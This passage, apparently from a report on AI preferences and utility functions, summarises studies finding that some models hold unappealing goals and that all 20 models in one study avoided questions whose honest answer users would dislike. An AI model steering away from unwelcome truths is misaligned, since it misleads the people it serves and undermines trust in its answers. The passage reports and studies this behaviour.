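Andrews proposes the penalties as an addition to other kinds of training, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still have terrible preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models in their study largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Wang and colleagues found a milder example in all 20 of their models, which avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. This aversion lowered such a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A utility function could represent that preference, and a model that became more consistent might avoid those questions every time.
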